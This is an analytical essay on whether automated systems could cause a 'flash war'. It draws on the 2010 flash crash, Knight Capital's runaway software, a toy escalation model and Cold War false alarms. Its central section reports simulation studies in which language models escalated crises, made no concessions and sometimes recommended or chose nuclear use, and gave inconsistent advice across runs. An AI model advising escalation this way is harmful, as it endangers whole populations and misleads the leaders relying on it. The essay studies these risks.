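The halt did not cover individual shares, and some of the most extreme prices came after it. Many small investors had left standing orders to sell if a share fell below a set price, and the crash triggered these orders when few buyers were left. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

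### Programs that behaved as usual

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency trading algorithms the primary drivers of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues, however, compared each group's trading on 6 May with the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded while prices fell, although the slower dealers did.

The high-frequency traders may still have contributed to the crash. On the ordinary days, they made about a third of all sales to buyers who had already posted a price, but 55 percent of the last hundred such sales before a price fell. Selling quickly just ahead of a drop does little harm on a calm day but could speed up a fall on a bad one. So a program can pass every test on normal days, behave the same way in a crisis, and still help to cause a crash. Armed forces have a harder testing problem, because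 they can't run their software against the rival's real system before a war.

It is also uncertain how much the five-second halt helped. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Five seconds gave people hardly any time to think, so if the halt helped, it probably did so by letting buy orders build up.

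Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 started arriving late, so traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and think the halt may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough to produce it.

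### Navinder Sarao

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his software typically placed four to six very large sell orders, priced just high enough that nobody would accept them, and repriced them whenever the market moved. On the day of the crash, it changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts. Shortly before the steepest fall, these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the market.

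Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He had already spent four months in jail when a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, a light sentence that reflected his help identifying other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

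Sarao's admission does not settle whether he helped cause the crash, because he knew which orders he had placed but not how thousands of other traders had responded. He also cancelled the software's orders at 2:40, five minutes before the halt. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether sell orders so far above the current price affect later prices, and found little or no relationship. They concluded that his spoofing was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, although they could not rule out that some programs were checking for this kind of order imbalance. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* adds that he behaved much the same way on other days, when the market did not crash.

 

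The evidence that Sarao was the main cause is weak, because a very large sale in a nervous market is enough to explain the crash. His spoofing still matters for the comparison with war. It is a crime in a market, but decoys and feigned attacks are ordinary military tactics, so military software will have to deal with many more false signals than trading software does.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

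On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of faulty software. The incident resembled a smaller flash crash, but the SEC traced the loss to an old function left in Knight's own order-sending program. Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which set off the old function. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, according to Courthouse News.

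WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed them as alerts. The orders then kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the firm's risk monitor had no link to its order system, so the monitor could not stop the orders automatically.

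Knight's malfunction did not depend on other firms overreacting, and Knight could have ended it alone by disconnecting one program. In 2010, Waddell & Reed could have stopped its own sale, but not other firms' selling. The Knight case is therefore a better comparison for a fault on one side, such as the Patriot battery's misidentification of a British aircraft, and provides little evidence about the fourth premise. But it does show that 45 minutes may not be enough to stop a malfunction if nobody knows which program to switch off.

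### An illustrative model of a spiral

A simple model with invented numbers separates two things that the phrase "flash war" tends to merge. Suppose that two countries set their alert levels by watching each other, and that each goes to 1.2 times the other's level. If one starts at 100, the other goes to 120 and the first then goes to 144. Each exchange, meaning one response by each side, multiplies the level by 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44. In general:

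*alert level after n exchanges = starting level × (one side's response × the other side's response)ⁿ*

| Responses of the two sides | Growth per exchange | Exchanges to pass ten times the start | Time at 10 minutes an exchange | Time at 10 seconds an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.44 | 7 | 70 minutes | 70 seconds |
| 1.2 and 0.9 | 1.08 | 30 | 5 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.96 | never | never | never |
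| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | never | never | never |

Whether the spiral grows depends on the two sides' responsiveness. If both respond at 0.9, the alarm dies out at any speed, and faster exchanges only make it die out sooner. If the spiral does grow, its speed determines whether people can interrupt it. Suppose officials need 20 minutes to notice what is happening and order their forces to hold. With an exchange every ten minutes, the alert level roughly doubles in that time, but with one every ten seconds, it passes ten times its starting level in just over a minute.

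One country can stop the growth without any agreement. If its rival responds at 1.2, it can do this by keeping its own response below about 0.83.

Aldrich and colleagues compared the 2010 flash crash with 9 August 2011, when the futures exchange handled a record number of messages. Markets were under similar stress and prices followed a similar path over the same hour, but there was no sudden collapse, so fast, heavy traffic was not enough to cause one. In their simulation, the risk depends on the ratio of fast traders to slower ones who judge what shares are worth. The slower traders steady the market because they don't just react to the latest price. Officials who verify a warning before responding could steady a crisis in the same way.

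Speed and responsiveness may be less separate than they are in the model. An officer with ten seconds to decide may have to take at face value a doubtful report that they could discount if they had ten minutes, which could push a response from 0.9 to 1.1. This is plausible, but time pressure made little difference to over-reliance in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment.

The model also gives each response a definite size, but the rival reacts to how large the response looks. The extra surveillance that players wanted in the CSIS exercises might count as 0.9 to the side that orders it and score 1.2 in the rival's software. Nobody has measured these numbers for the United States and China, and they would probably change during a crisis. The fourth premise is safe in its modest form, that each side watches what the other does, but whether each response is stronger than the last is an open question.

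### Where the comparison with war fails

The futures exchange could halt everyone's trading at once because every order went through it, but no one can pause the American and Chinese armed forces together. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts that this makes an ordinary circuit breaker impractical in combat, and proposes one based on a treaty instead. Even the stock market's safeguards were incomplete in 2010. The SEC told Congress that the Dow's fall of 9.16 percent was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, and regulators added circuit breakers for individual stocks only after the crash.

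The exchanges also undid some of the damage after the close by cancelling the trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from earlier ones. An investor who had sold at half price still took the loss. Governments can similarly reverse some military moves, such as raising an alert or sending a ship, but not a missile strike.

Market failures also give regulators more chances to learn. Kirilenko and colleagues point to sudden swings in the market for US government debt on 15 October 2014, and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal". Regulators can study each one and change the rules before the next. Nuclear powers can't safely learn this way, because the first failure they learn from could be a war.

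Some of the differences make war less prone to this kind of spiral. A trader who stops buying in a crash makes it worse because sellers have one fewer buyer, whereas a government that does nothing usually weakens a spiral because its rival has nothing new to react to. This is the best argument for what Defense One (2015) called a "human circuit breaker", a person in the loop who can stop an automated process. But people can also make a spiral worse. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that investors deepened the crash by selling some of their holdings.

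Distance also helps, because leaders can call back the warship in the freighter example during its 14 hours at sea, whereas a sell order takes effect in a fraction of a second.

### Cyber operations and other fast domains

Cyber operations resemble markets most closely. Programs can detect an intrusion, block it and strike back without waiting for weapons or forces to travel, and each side may make thousands of moves a day. Engineers can reverse some of the damage by restoring files and reconnecting networks. Defenders also see many small attacks and can learn from them. But cyberspace has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both sides, and a victim may not know who attacked.

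A spiral confined to computer networks might do a lot of damage without becoming a war. It becomes more dangerous when it reaches systems that armed forces use to see or communicate. If Chinese defensive software cut an American satellite link that also carried missile warnings, US commanders could think an attack was starting, even though no Chinese officer chose that target.

Air and missile defence can be just as fast, because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But it differs from a market because nobody can reverse a shot and an engagement usually ends when one side runs out of targets or missiles. Ships and ground forces are much slower.

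Machine advice to leaders normally belongs in the ten-minute column of the table, because each exchange has to wait for human approval. In the PRISM story, the spiral takes 33 minutes from the first alert to a Chinese attack, with only a few decisions along the way, so the leaders respond too strongly rather than too often. The exception to the ten-minute pace is any preparation that software may start without asking, as China's does in the story. Even if two governments each required a president's approval for every shot, these preparations could still react to each other every ten seconds.

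## What language models recommend in simulated crises

In the illustrative model, a spiral grows only if the product of the two sides' responses is greater than one. Leaders who follow a machine's advice let it influence how strongly they respond, so it matters whether that advice leans towards escalation, as the argument's fifth premise claims. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating 2026), the top US general in South Korea told reporters that he already consults ChatGPT regularly to help with command decisions.

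The evidence on what language models recommend in crises between nuclear powers comes from simulations, in which researchers describe an invented crisis and ask the model what to do. There is no public record of what a model has recommended in a real one.

### The studies of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let models run invented nations. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. Most of them escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

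*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts played through a fictional US-China crisis in teams, and the models responded to the same crisis in separate simulations. Nuclear weapons were not an option. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on particular actions. Changes to the scenario also shifted the models' answers.

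The results depended on the model and on whether it decided for a team directly or first wrote out a discussion between the team's members. These discussions were implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices, which suggests that it was not really simulating different people. The study is old for this field, but it is still the best test of the fifth premise because most later studies have no human players to compare the models with.

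### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The two invented countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

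On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice first. The ladder's 30 options were eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure, and ten steps involving nuclear weapons. Payne numbered the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

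| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The study's most quoted figure is that 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller nuclear weapons. That figure is probably a little too high because it counts every game in which either side reached step 450 or higher. The steps at 850 and 950 are threats, which a model could make without having fired anything.

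The table also includes accidental escalations. Payne gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating by one to three steps more than intended, and the rival could not tell that this was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents of this kind. It had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one case.

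Even allowing for this, the models were very willing to escalate. None of them chose any of the eight concessions, and they returned to pre-crisis positions in only 6.9 percent of their moves. Threats seldom worked, since after one side made a nuclear-level move, the other lowered its own level of escalation only 25 percent of the time.

### What the deadlines show

Nine of the games could run for 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline, counting both sides when it played itself. Its average level of action rose from 78 to 200 with a deadline. The averages for Claude and Gemini hardly moved, so the large effect of deadlines was specific to GPT-5.2.

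The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the leader learned that the side striking first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, defeat meant the end of the nation's independence. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The best evidence that the deadline itself had an effect comes from a contest over mining rights, in which GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

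Games with these deadlines show how a model responds to a warning that time is running out, which a hurried officer might well give it. They do not reproduce a shortage of decision time, because a model with 15 turns left can write as much analysis on each turn as a model with 40.

### Whether the games ask for escalation

No model made a concession, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the scoring offers a simple explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory, and a bigger gap brought a bigger gain, so a model that made a concession while its rival stood firm would lose territory. Threats to destroy cities also earned their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave models a reason to use one before making such threats.

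*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found more restraint in a differently designed game. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players could propose any move and set their own aims. They avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only in the version where one side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

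League and Dawson suspect that the goal caused the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. They also cannot say how much of the difference between their results and Payne's is due to the goals and how much to the free choice of moves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from, which contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about calming a crisis. Both explanations could be right, since a goal might bring out habits learned from the training text.

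If goals do cause escalation, that is only partly reassuring, because a real headquarters would probably give its software a goal too, such as keeping a strait open or preventing a landing.

Payne's rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In a different scenario, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. In the terms of the spiral model, only the GPT-5.2 pair kept their responses small enough to contain the crisis.

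Restraint also had drawbacks. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, which learned that they could pressure it safely. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a similar result with human opponents. A team playing China backed down against a US National Security Council run by people. The team attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast, when it faced a council run by AI that signalled it was trying to minimise confrontation. The players on the China team were Americans, and one such contest proves little, but the result suggests that less escalatory advice is not always safer.

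### Asking for a single recommendation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing models as advisers. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a named country in scenarios that international relations experts wrote. Seventy-six of the 151 scenarios concerned a crisis or conflict, and in these the models chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order.

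Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini chose no escalation in 58 percent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent.

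These figures look far lower than Payne's, partly because they are shares of answers, while Payne's are shares of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, almost half of such games would include it. Differences in the scoring and the stories may explain the large gap that remains.

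The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who has already made up their mind could therefore keep asking until a model agrees. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a given question, someone who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

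The models' recommendations also varied by country. On average, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. China's rate was just below Britain's. Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the models' explanations mentioned those policies. In a follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

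Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear share by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models. It had no significant effect on the other five. Alarming language can therefore shift the advice towards escalation, but the effect in this test was much smaller than Payne's results would suggest.

Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so there is no human baseline for judging whether recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 or 23 percent of answers is reckless, normal or cautious.

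### What moves a model towards intervention

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which facts make a model favour war. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played a national leader and gave a score from 0 to 100 for ordering an invasion. Chupilkin varied seven facts, such as the expected number of deaths, in each of five scenarios. This produced 640 versions, and the model scored each one 100 times.

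The average score was 35. Strong public support at home raised it by 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9, and heavy military losses, economic damage and civilian deaths each lowered it by 6 to 8. Telling the model that its window of opportunity was closing added only about one point.

Two of the scenarios resemble a war over Taiwan. The average score was 30 for the power that claimed the island and 43 for the power that might defend it. The second figure is hard to interpret because the one question Chupilkin prints for all five scenarios is whether to invade Country B, and in the defender's scenario Country B is the island that has asked for help.

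Chupilkin also ran one scenario, which resembles Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, on four other models. The results appear to vary widely, although Chupilkin calls them remarkably consistent. GPT-4o's average score was 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 39. A high chance of victory raised GPT-4o mini's score by 25 points but lowered Claude's by 8. A closing window of opportunity raised Claude's score by 19 points and had no significant effect on GPT-4o mini's. All of these models are now old, but their results differ enough that it is risky to predict one model's reaction to urgency from another's.

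### The Hoover games

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has run crisis games with human players for years. In 2018 she devised one that simulates a fast-moving nuclear conflict. People including former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played it 115 times, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*.

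Another of her games concerns AI in a crisis between the United States and China. A players' brief from the Hoover Institution (2023) describes a fictional crisis of this kind set in 2026. Keating took part in a session in autumn 2025. Its script was set in May 2026, and none of the events in it happened.

Keating's group, political staffers and China specialists, played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. In the script, the United States announces new missiles for Taiwan, China holds large exercises, and an American aircraft carrier arrives. A Chinese naval commander then asks to switch on an AI system that can coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The system has been 95 percent accurate in tests but has never been used in combat. The players agreed, on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later, the system malfunctions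 and kills American troops, and the two countries come close to war.

Every group that played this session kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This is good evidence that policy specialists hesitate to let software fire weapons on its own. It is weak evidence of how they would treat machine advice, because the players had to decide how much authority to give a weapon system, not whether to believe a software warning of an attack.

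Schneider has also had chatbots play her games, and Keating reports that she found a readiness to escalate similar to what Payne found. Other researchers have found that suitable instructions can make a model's suggestions less escalatory. A careful headquarters could use such instructions, but it would have to test them on the model it used.

### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

Most of these studies put the model in the leader's place. A leader has to choose one action, while an adviser can offer several and explain the risks of each, and the leader can reject the advice. A model that chooses aggressive actions as leader might still write a balanced briefing as an adviser. Or it might write a briefing that looks balanced but includes a nuclear threat among its options, which could make the threat seem more normal than it is.

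Models can also respond differently to a game because nobody actually dies in it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Some of the models also recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A commander who asks about a real war may therefore get a refusal or a more cautious answer than these simulations suggest.

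People also behave differently in games than in real crises. *Play to prevent* (European Leadership Network, 2025) recounts that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its human players. It is fairer to compare the models with people playing the same game than with the historical record. Payne uses the historical record when calling the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high.

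The studies also leave out the option to check the facts before acting, which is the recommendation that matters most for preventing a flash war. Payne's ladder has no step for confirming a report or telephoning the rival. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their options omit private messages and requests for more information. When they repeated some escalation questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models picked it 19 percent of the time.

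There are hints that models would call for verification if they could. In one of Payne's games, the scenario included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack. Claude first returned its forces to their pre-crisis positions, explaining that acting on flawed intelligence could set off the exchange it wanted to prevent. It later escalated and won.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models than the ones in these studies, and the newer models may behave differently. The results show no steady trend toward more or less escalation as models get stronger. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for models that have a goal of winning and a list of military options, but unproven for models that advise a cautious leader.

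An experiment on advice would need teams of experienced officials to make the decisions. Some teams would get a briefing from a model, some from human staff, and some would get none. Each team would record a decision before and after reading its briefing, much as participants did in the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues used to measure deference. The organisers would decide in advance what the rival intended and plant a false warning, so they would know which advice was wrong. Teams would have to be free to wait, ask for another source or call the other side, and some would have much less time than others. The organisers would also need several models and many briefings from each, because a single answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

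Such an experiment would have to be large. If 20 percent of teams would order a strike without a model's advice and 40 percent would with it, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With five officials per team, comparing just two groups would take about 800 people, whereas CSIS had 29 players. Schneider ran more than a hundred wargames in five years, according to the Hoover Institution, so an experiment of this size is possible, but developers would probably replace the models several times before it ended.

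## What Cold War false alarms and earlier US-China crises show

Nobody has run such an experiment, but during the Cold War, American and Soviet officers had minutes to judge computer warnings of nuclear attack that turned out to be false. None of the warnings led to a launch. The officers' reasons for doubting the warnings matter here because AI advice could strengthen some of those reasons and remove others.

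### Test data on a live display, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike that was actually a simulation. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Technicians were testing software on NORAD's computer, and the simulated attack somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

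Harold Brown, the defence secretary, gave President Carter a fairly reassuring account of the false alarm in a memo collected in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have picked them up showed nothing, and satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. According to Brown, no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

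AI software could have detected the contradiction between the warning display and the raw sensor data within a second, but only if it had access to both. Given only the display, it would have produced a clear summary of an attack that wasn't happening.

The best-known story about this alarm suggests that people further from the sensors were readier to believe it. In his memoirs, the former CIA director Robert Gates writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning saying that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from phoning Carter when he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, may have the wrong date. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts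 the 1979 alarm shortly before nine in the morning, and the time and numbers in Gates's account fit an alarm in June 1980 better.

Soviet leaders also learned of the alarm, at the latest when American newspapers reported it. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter on 14 November that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States took almost three weeks to reply, and called his message inaccurate and unacceptable.

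### The faulty chip of 1980

A 46-cent chip caused the alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some of them with twos.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display later showed 200 missiles from submarines, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, the emergency conference ended 32 minutes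 after the first false reading.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) found that officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

The alarm nevertheless continued. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD gave the all-clear after about three minutes. But 21 minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to a higher level, which caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig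 finds far too generous. On 6 June, the false numbers came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and Strategic Air Command started its engines again. It kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

Hart and Goldwater defend starting the engines as prudent, since bombers have only minutes to escape an attack, and point out that people prevented any irreversible action. That is fair, but the officers' procedures kept them responding to a warning they no longer believed. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little. He asks readers to imagine that the display had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI instead of a few odd numbers. A call to NORAD might not have resolved the doubt if the officers there didn't know how the AI had reached its assessment.

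Two of the three reasons for doubt arose because the false data were crude. A language model that combined the displays into one briefing might have left out the missiles that had "already landed" and given a single number, making the attack look more plausible. The absence of any sensor detections would still have been a good reason for doubt, as long as officers could see the sensor data directly. After June 1980, the Air Force told the duty officer at Strategic Air Command to check NORAD's data against the sensors' own data under most conditions before alerting the crews.

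American officers also had plenty of practice. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that the command posts held between January 1979 and June 1980:

| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine check of a signal or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Check of a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

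That is about seven conferences a day, and none concerned a real attack. One of the four threat assessments, on 3 October 1979, began when a falling piece of rocket registered on radar as a missile off Oregon. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, took the call at 4 a.m. and later said it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

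Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one, and a State Department adviser complained of complacency. AI that filtered out the routine alarms would reduce this danger, but it would also give officers less practice at recognising false alarms.

### Petrov's five missiles, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported a missile launch in the United States, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says sunlight was probably to blame. The satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line that night, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

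The satellites could give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes of warning, while radar gave at most 15. Waiting for radar to confirm an attack would have used about half the warning time. Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* gives his reasons: he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing.

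The magazine's title probably gives Petrov too much credit. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and several levels of command stood between Petrov and any decision to launch. Soviet plans at the time also called for retaliation after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, not for a launch on a warning alone. But Petrov did not know how his superiors would react, and contradicting the computer took courage.

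Scharre has asked what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. An image-recognition model trained on missile launches might also have mistaken the reflected sunlight for a launch, because such a rare reflection would hardly have appeared in its training data. A system that also tracked the sun's position could have warned that the satellite was pointed almost straight into reflected light, but only if someone had thought of the problem beforehand. A current language model could easily produce Petrov's argument about the five missiles, which has been repeated in print for decades. But that argument is risky to rely on, because a real attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

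The Soviet Union appears to have dealt with the problem by adding another source of evidence. The next year, it began using a satellite in a different orbit so that at least one satellite could always see the missile fields without reflections.

On ChinaTalk, the former State Department official Chris McGuire argued that AI will greatly help early warning and that the president must keep the decision to launch. Better detection might have prevented the 1983 false alarm, when a sensor misread sunlight, but it would not have prevented those of 1979 and June 1980, when the sensors worked correctly and the errors arose in the computers that passed on the results.

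### RYAN and the search for signs of a first strike

Those alarms concerned whether missiles were in the air. RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", was meant to find out whether the West was planning to launch them. RYAN is therefore the closest precedent for AI advice about a rival's intentions.

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the effort to his officers in 1981. He told them their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, although he had no evidence that NATO intended one, according to the National Security Archive (2018). East Germany's foreign intelligence service joined the effort, and the two services worked on it until 1989, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War* by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer.

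Fear of losing decision time was part of the motive for RYAN. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, which could reach the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Andropov told a West German politician that the flight time would be closer to six minutes. KGB instructions from February 1983 said that RYAN should lengthen the "period of anticipation" in which the Soviet Union could respond. The National Security Archive takes this to mean that the Soviet Union could strike first.

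The instructions gave KGB stations abroad 20 tasks, such as finding out where government leaders would shelter and watching the activities of church leaders. The stations had to report on some questions at least every two weeks. Many of the indicators were poor, but others, such as activity at missile depots, could have given real warning.

The programme also had a computer model called VRYAN, an early decision-support system. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a secret 1990 report. A special KGB unit used the model to measure the balance of power and to warn if the Soviet Union had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* reports that the model weighed more than 40,000 pieces of data, and quotes the board's view that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it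 during the war scare.

Scharre told Rodriguez that much of the data was worthless because the KGB judged its agents on how much they reported. An agent who found nothing alarming had a reason to send something anyway. Moscow could then see the reports as grounds for more concern and ask for more.

AI could solve part of this problem. Software can count cars outside a ministry from satellite images every hour, and career concerns wouldn't affect its count. But nobody would know how much weight to give the result. Scharre points out that engineers can't test forecasts of a surprise attack the way they can test a self-driving car on real roads. RYAN's reports were fortnightly, so it is a precedent for misjudging intentions, but not for doing so at high speed.

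### How near war came in 1983

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack.

The National Security Archive argues that the fear was real and reached the Politburo. That same month, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, said publicly that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for war. A general in the Soviet missile forces recalled that his unit had gone on combat alert but never came close to launching. The archive found no evidence that a launch was imminent.

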